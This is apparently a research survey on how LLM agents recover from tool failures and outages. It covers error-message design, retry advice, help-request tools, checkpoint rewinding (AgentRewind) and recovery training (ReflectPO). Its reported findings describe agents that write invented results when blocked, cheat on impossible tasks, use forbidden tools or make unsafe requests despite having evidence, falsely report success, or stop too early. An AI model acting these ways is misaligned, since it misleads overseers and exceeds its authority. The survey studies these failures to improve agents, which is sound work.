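| A check shows that the two versions can't share one order database | The smaller goal is unsafe; all regions can still run 2.3 | Put Europe and Asia back on 2.3, then stop and ask for help |

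Even for the first report, the harness has to check which version is running if the call timed out, because the service may have installed the update before the connection failed. Woo and colleagues warn that repeating a call that changes something, such as a payment, can duplicate its effect.

An agent that proposes a smaller goal is proposing a new setpoint, whereas back-calculation leaves the setpoint alone. The proposal resembles the simpler precaution of limiting the setpoint to what the actuator can deliver. The person who set the goal should normally approve the change, because the agent may not know whether two regions out of three would be useful.

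### Error messages that name a possible action

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared ordinary error messages with feedback that gave the error's location, the faulty value and the alternatives a checking program would accept. In 50 text-adventure games with a limit of four calls, the fuller feedback raised the success rate by 44 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 42 for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the gain came from the list of alternatives, and the location and faulty value alone had little effect. But a checking program can list acceptable actions only if they have already been worked out, which is easier in a game than in an outage.

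The agent also has to be able to take the suggested action. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examined 150 widely used servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Of the servers' 3,001 error messages, 949 gave a next step. Half of those steps depended on something the server can't detect, such as whether the reader has a terminal.

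Xu and Wu then made tool calls fail in simulated tasks and resumed each task from the same saved state with different messages. The agents could use only the simulated services' tools. The table shows the percentage of runs that recovered from each of three kinds of failure, averaged over five OpenAI models.

| Message | Expired login | Missing permission | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61 | 0 | 59 |
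| The cause | 82 | 0 | 5 |
| The cause and a general step, such as "Wait before retrying." | 84 | 28 | 6 |
| The cause and the tool to call | 84 | 53 | 88 |
| The cause and a step the agent can't take | 45 | 0 | 8 |

Accurate information can make an agent give up. When a call failed because of a rate limit (a cap on how often a program may call a service), agents recovered in 59% of runs after the uninformative message, but in only 5% after a message that gave the true cause. Blind retrying worked in this simulation because the repeated call succeeded immediately, but in a long outage, giving up would have been the better choice.

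When a message asked for a terminal command that the agent couldn't run, recovery from an expired login fell most for the most capable model, GPT-6 Astra. The drop was 69 points for Astra and 18 points for GPT-5.5. Astra recovered in only 6% of runs, although it had a login tool on its list. When the error was in the agent's own call, such as a missing field, the wording of the message made almost no difference.

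The deployment agent may therefore need a message that specifies the deployment call and when to repeat it. If the agent has no clock, the harness has to handle the delay.

### Whether a retry can succeed

Woo and colleagues built software that classifies errors as temporary, fixable, permanent or ambiguous. For the first three kinds, it adds a sentence of advice, for example that the same call should succeed on a retry. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of failing tools, the advice raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion. On a second benchmark, which has longer conversations, the advice had no measurable effect.

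The gain on ToolMaze came even though the software gave correct advice for only 29.8% of the explicit errors. It gave wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. An alternative program that knew the type of every planted fault scored 17 to 19 points higher. Tasks with a permanent fault could not be completed, so a "success" on one means only that the agent stopped.

In a small test resembling the last stage of the deployment example, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the advice, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs, after a single request each time. Without the advice, Qwen3-8B reported it in 67% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%. In the other runs, the agents wrote a file of invented results.

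The position of the advice mattered as well as its content. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of permanent errors when it received the ordinary error message. It stopped in only 2% of cases when the software deleted the failed call and appended a note containing the advice to the user's earlier request. It stopped in every case when the same note came in a new message after the failed call.

### Agents that have the evidence and continue

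Better information can't help much if the agent already has it. In the software-repair experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents facing a lasting barrier collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs to show that they needed outside help. This took an average of 7.5 steps, and they then made another 38.9 tool calls on average. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agents had that evidence. PropensityBench likewise told agents that the fault was in the backend, and many still used the forbidden tool.

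An agent can have the evidence in its context without drawing the right conclusion. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed essential tools from 1,036 tasks and told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. The models had to notice from the remaining tools that something was missing. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued with 23.5% of the tasks and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. A weakness of this measure is that an agent that always stopped would get a perfect score.

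A harness that detects a missing tool can report it to the agent instead of relying on the model's judgement. But the repair experiment suggests that many agents also need an acceptable way to stop.

### An explicit way to stop or ask for help

Chen and colleagues gave their agents a tool that ends the run and requests human help. The table compares matched runs under lasting barriers, averaged over eight models.

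| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs stopped at the step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The agents without the tool could still finish by marking their work as unverified. The tool came with instructions to use it for barriers the agent couldn't remove, and the experiment doesn't separate the tool's effect from that of the instructions.

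The benefit depended on the model. The share of runs stopped at the limit fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, but Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help in only 19.7% of its runs. For Qwen, the researchers added a monitor to the harness that detected telling combinations of failures, such as a denied edit, a file owned by the administrator and a refused attempt to change the file's permissions. When the monitor detected one, it added a reminder to review what work was still possible, along with a partly completed request for help.

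This is close to back-calculation, because the harness compares what the agent attempted with what happened and feeds the result back. In the experiment where a script removed the barrier after the agent asked for help, the monitor raised the share of blocked runs in which the agent asked from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share of successful repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on tasks without a fault hardly changed.

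An easy exit can also make agents stop too soon. GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate under temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7% when it had the help tool. One precaution is to tell the agent when not to stop. The longer of two quitting instructions in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) does this.

Zhong and colleagues gave agents impossible coding tasks and let them end a run by flagging the task for a human. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Such evidence is scarce. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a gap between benchmarks that measure whether agents stop and those that measure whether they exceed their authority.

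When an agent is right to stop, it also has to give the next person enough information to continue. Chen and colleagues check whether a request for help states the obstacle, the agent's progress, the help it needs and the condition for resuming. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 requests and found that nearly all described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. In the deployment example, such a request could omit that Europe and Asia already run the new version.

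### Returning to an earlier state

If the agent has made damaging changes, it may be better to go back than to continue. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that saves a pair of records before each decision by the model: the context and the files in the agent's workspace. A rewind works as follows:

1. The agent decides that it is stuck and requests a list of earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each.
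2. It chooses one and writes a note about the failed attempt, such as a disproved assumption or another approach to try.
3. The system restores the files, removing new ones and bringing back deleted ones.
4. It restores the context from the same moment and adds the notes from all previous rewinds.
5. The agent continues from there. The system reads the earlier steps from a log and doesn't run them again.

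Resetting a controller changes its sum of past errors but not the room, whereas AgentRewind also returns the environment to an earlier state. Because of the notes, AgentRewind is more like preloading, where the designer sets the sum to a useful value, than like a reset to zero.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks they adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order. After each submission, the agent learns only about the first requirement it failed. A run ends when the agent meets every requirement or fails the same one in five submissions in a row.

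Without rewinding, seven models had success rates ranging from 28.0% for Kimi K2.5 to 73.2% for Qwen3.7-Max. The researchers then compared four strategies with two of the models. "Progress" is the share of requirements met before the first failure. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4: success | GPT-5.4: progress | GPT-5.4 mini: success | GPT-5.4 mini: progress |
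|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2 | 81.4 | 33.7 | 64.6 |
| Restart from the beginning, with notes | 78.0 | 88.8 | 43.1 | 64.5 |
| Continue, with a safety check on each action | 34.1 | 54.4 | 36.2 | 64.5 |
| AgentRewind | 87.8 | 94.3 | 51.2 | 73.5 |

AgentRewind came first on every measure. Its lead was statistically significant in 11 of 12 comparisons, the exception being GPT-5.4 mini's success rate compared with restarting. In another test, agents continued each of 50 failed runs from the same point, with and without AgentRewind. They completed 30% of the runs with it and 8% without it.

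One task shows why an intermediate checkpoint can be better than a full restart. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical images and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. In the run without rewinding, it ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. It created replacements, but they didn't match the originals. Restarting restored the originals but discarded the finished repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept its repairs and completed the task.

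MettleBench suits AgentRewind well. It includes a task only if doing the work in the wrong order makes it fail, so hard-to-reverse mistakes often cause failure. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a more general set of 89 tasks, AgentRewind raised success from 78.7% to 83.1%, or by four tasks, while restarting lowered it to 70.8%. The runs had no limit on steps or computing, so the strategies may have used different amounts of each.

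### Clearing the context but leaving the changes

Zhuang and colleagues removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, using GPT-5.4:

| Version | Success on MettleBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8 |
| Context not restored | 65.9 |
| No rewinding | 62.2 |
| No notes from failed attempts | 51.2 |
| Files not restored | 43.9 |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than never going back, because it leaves the agent working in an environment that its context no longer describes. If the deployment agent loses the record of updating Europe, it may plan as though all three regions still run version 2.3. It may also mistake its own half-finished settings file for one the shop's engineers wrote. The agent still had its notes from the failed attempt in this test, but they evidently did not make up for the missing record.

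An agent has no sensor like a thermostat's that registers such changes by itself, so it can overlook a change it doesn't remember.

Rewinding without the notes also did more harm than not rewinding, probably because the same context tends to lead to the same mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* gives this reason for the harm of deleting failed calls.

### Actions that cannot be undone

AgentRewind restores files in the workspace, but it can't reverse network requests or calls to outside services. If the deployment agent has put version 2.4 online in Europe and emailed the customers, restoring its files doesn't undo either. Putting Europe back on 2.3 would take a new deployment, and the emails can't be recalled.

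Rewinding can add to the damage, because it removes the record of these calls from the agent's context. The agent may send the emails again unless its note mentions them. A harness could reduce this risk by keeping a separate list of outside actions and inserting it after every rewind.

The MettleBench results also provide little evidence about outages. Every task has a known solution, and the agents mostly had to recover from their own mistakes, whereas going back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't bring a service back online.

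### Training agents to recover on their own

Another approach is to train the model to notice and correct its mistakes without a rewind. Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, first measured how often Qwen3-8B does this without extra training. On two tool-use benchmarks, BFCL-v3 and τ²-bench, a judging model found errors in 83.7% of runs, and the agent later corrected only 18.7% of its wrong steps.

ReflectPO creates examples of recovery during reinforcement learning:

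1. The model attempts each task several times.
2. A program finds points where attempts split and led to different results, and places where an attempt went round in a loop.
3. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider.
4. The program restores the environment at a suitable point, adds the hint and lets the model continue.
5. Training strengthens the new actions if they led to a better result than the original attempt, and weakens them if the result was worse.

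The training step leaves out the hint, so the model learns to recover without it. The table shows the overall percentage scores on the two tests.

| Model | Before training | Best competing method | ReflectPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.6 | 42.8 | 45.4 |

The recovery examples added only about 2 of the larger model's nearly 6 points of gain, since the rest of the method reached 43.2% without them. With this method, the agent later corrected a share of its wrong steps 2.5 points higher than with a standard training method, which had barely changed that share. The trained model still left roughly four out of five wrong steps uncorrected.

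These scores can't be compared directly with AgentRewind's, because the models and tasks differ. ReflectPO needs saved states only during training, so the trained agent can try to recover where no checkpoint exists. But it has to repair the damage from its current state, and it can't restore an overwritten file without a copy. AgentRewind can restore the file, but it depends on an outside check to show the agent that it is stuck.

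### Which guarantees are lost

With back-calculation, an engineer who knows the actuator's limit and the effect of each correction can predict how large the excess will get. An agent's harness rarely has either piece of information.

The limit is uncertain because a harness can rarely rule out every other permitted route, and an outage can end at any moment. Error messages often don't resolve this uncertainty, as the patchy advice on ToolMaze showed.

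Agents' responses to a correction vary too. Whether a model stops can depend on where the same advice appears. A correction may even have the wrong effect, as when telling agents the true cause of a rate limit made them abandon a call that would have worked. By contrast, the correction in back-calculation always moves the command back towards the limit.

A harness therefore can't guarantee a maximum excess or a recovery time. Stability proofs such as Kothare and Morari's aren't available either, because they start from a mathematical description of how the loop responds, and no such description of a language model holds across prompts and model versions. Integral action also guarantees that a settled loop has no remaining error, but this doesn't hold for an agent, which can settle by giving up or by falsely reporting success.

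Ordinary code can still enforce some limits. A step cap ends the run, a withheld permission blocks a tool, and a backup restores the files it covers. None of these ensures that the deployment agent will go back to the normal service once that service works again.
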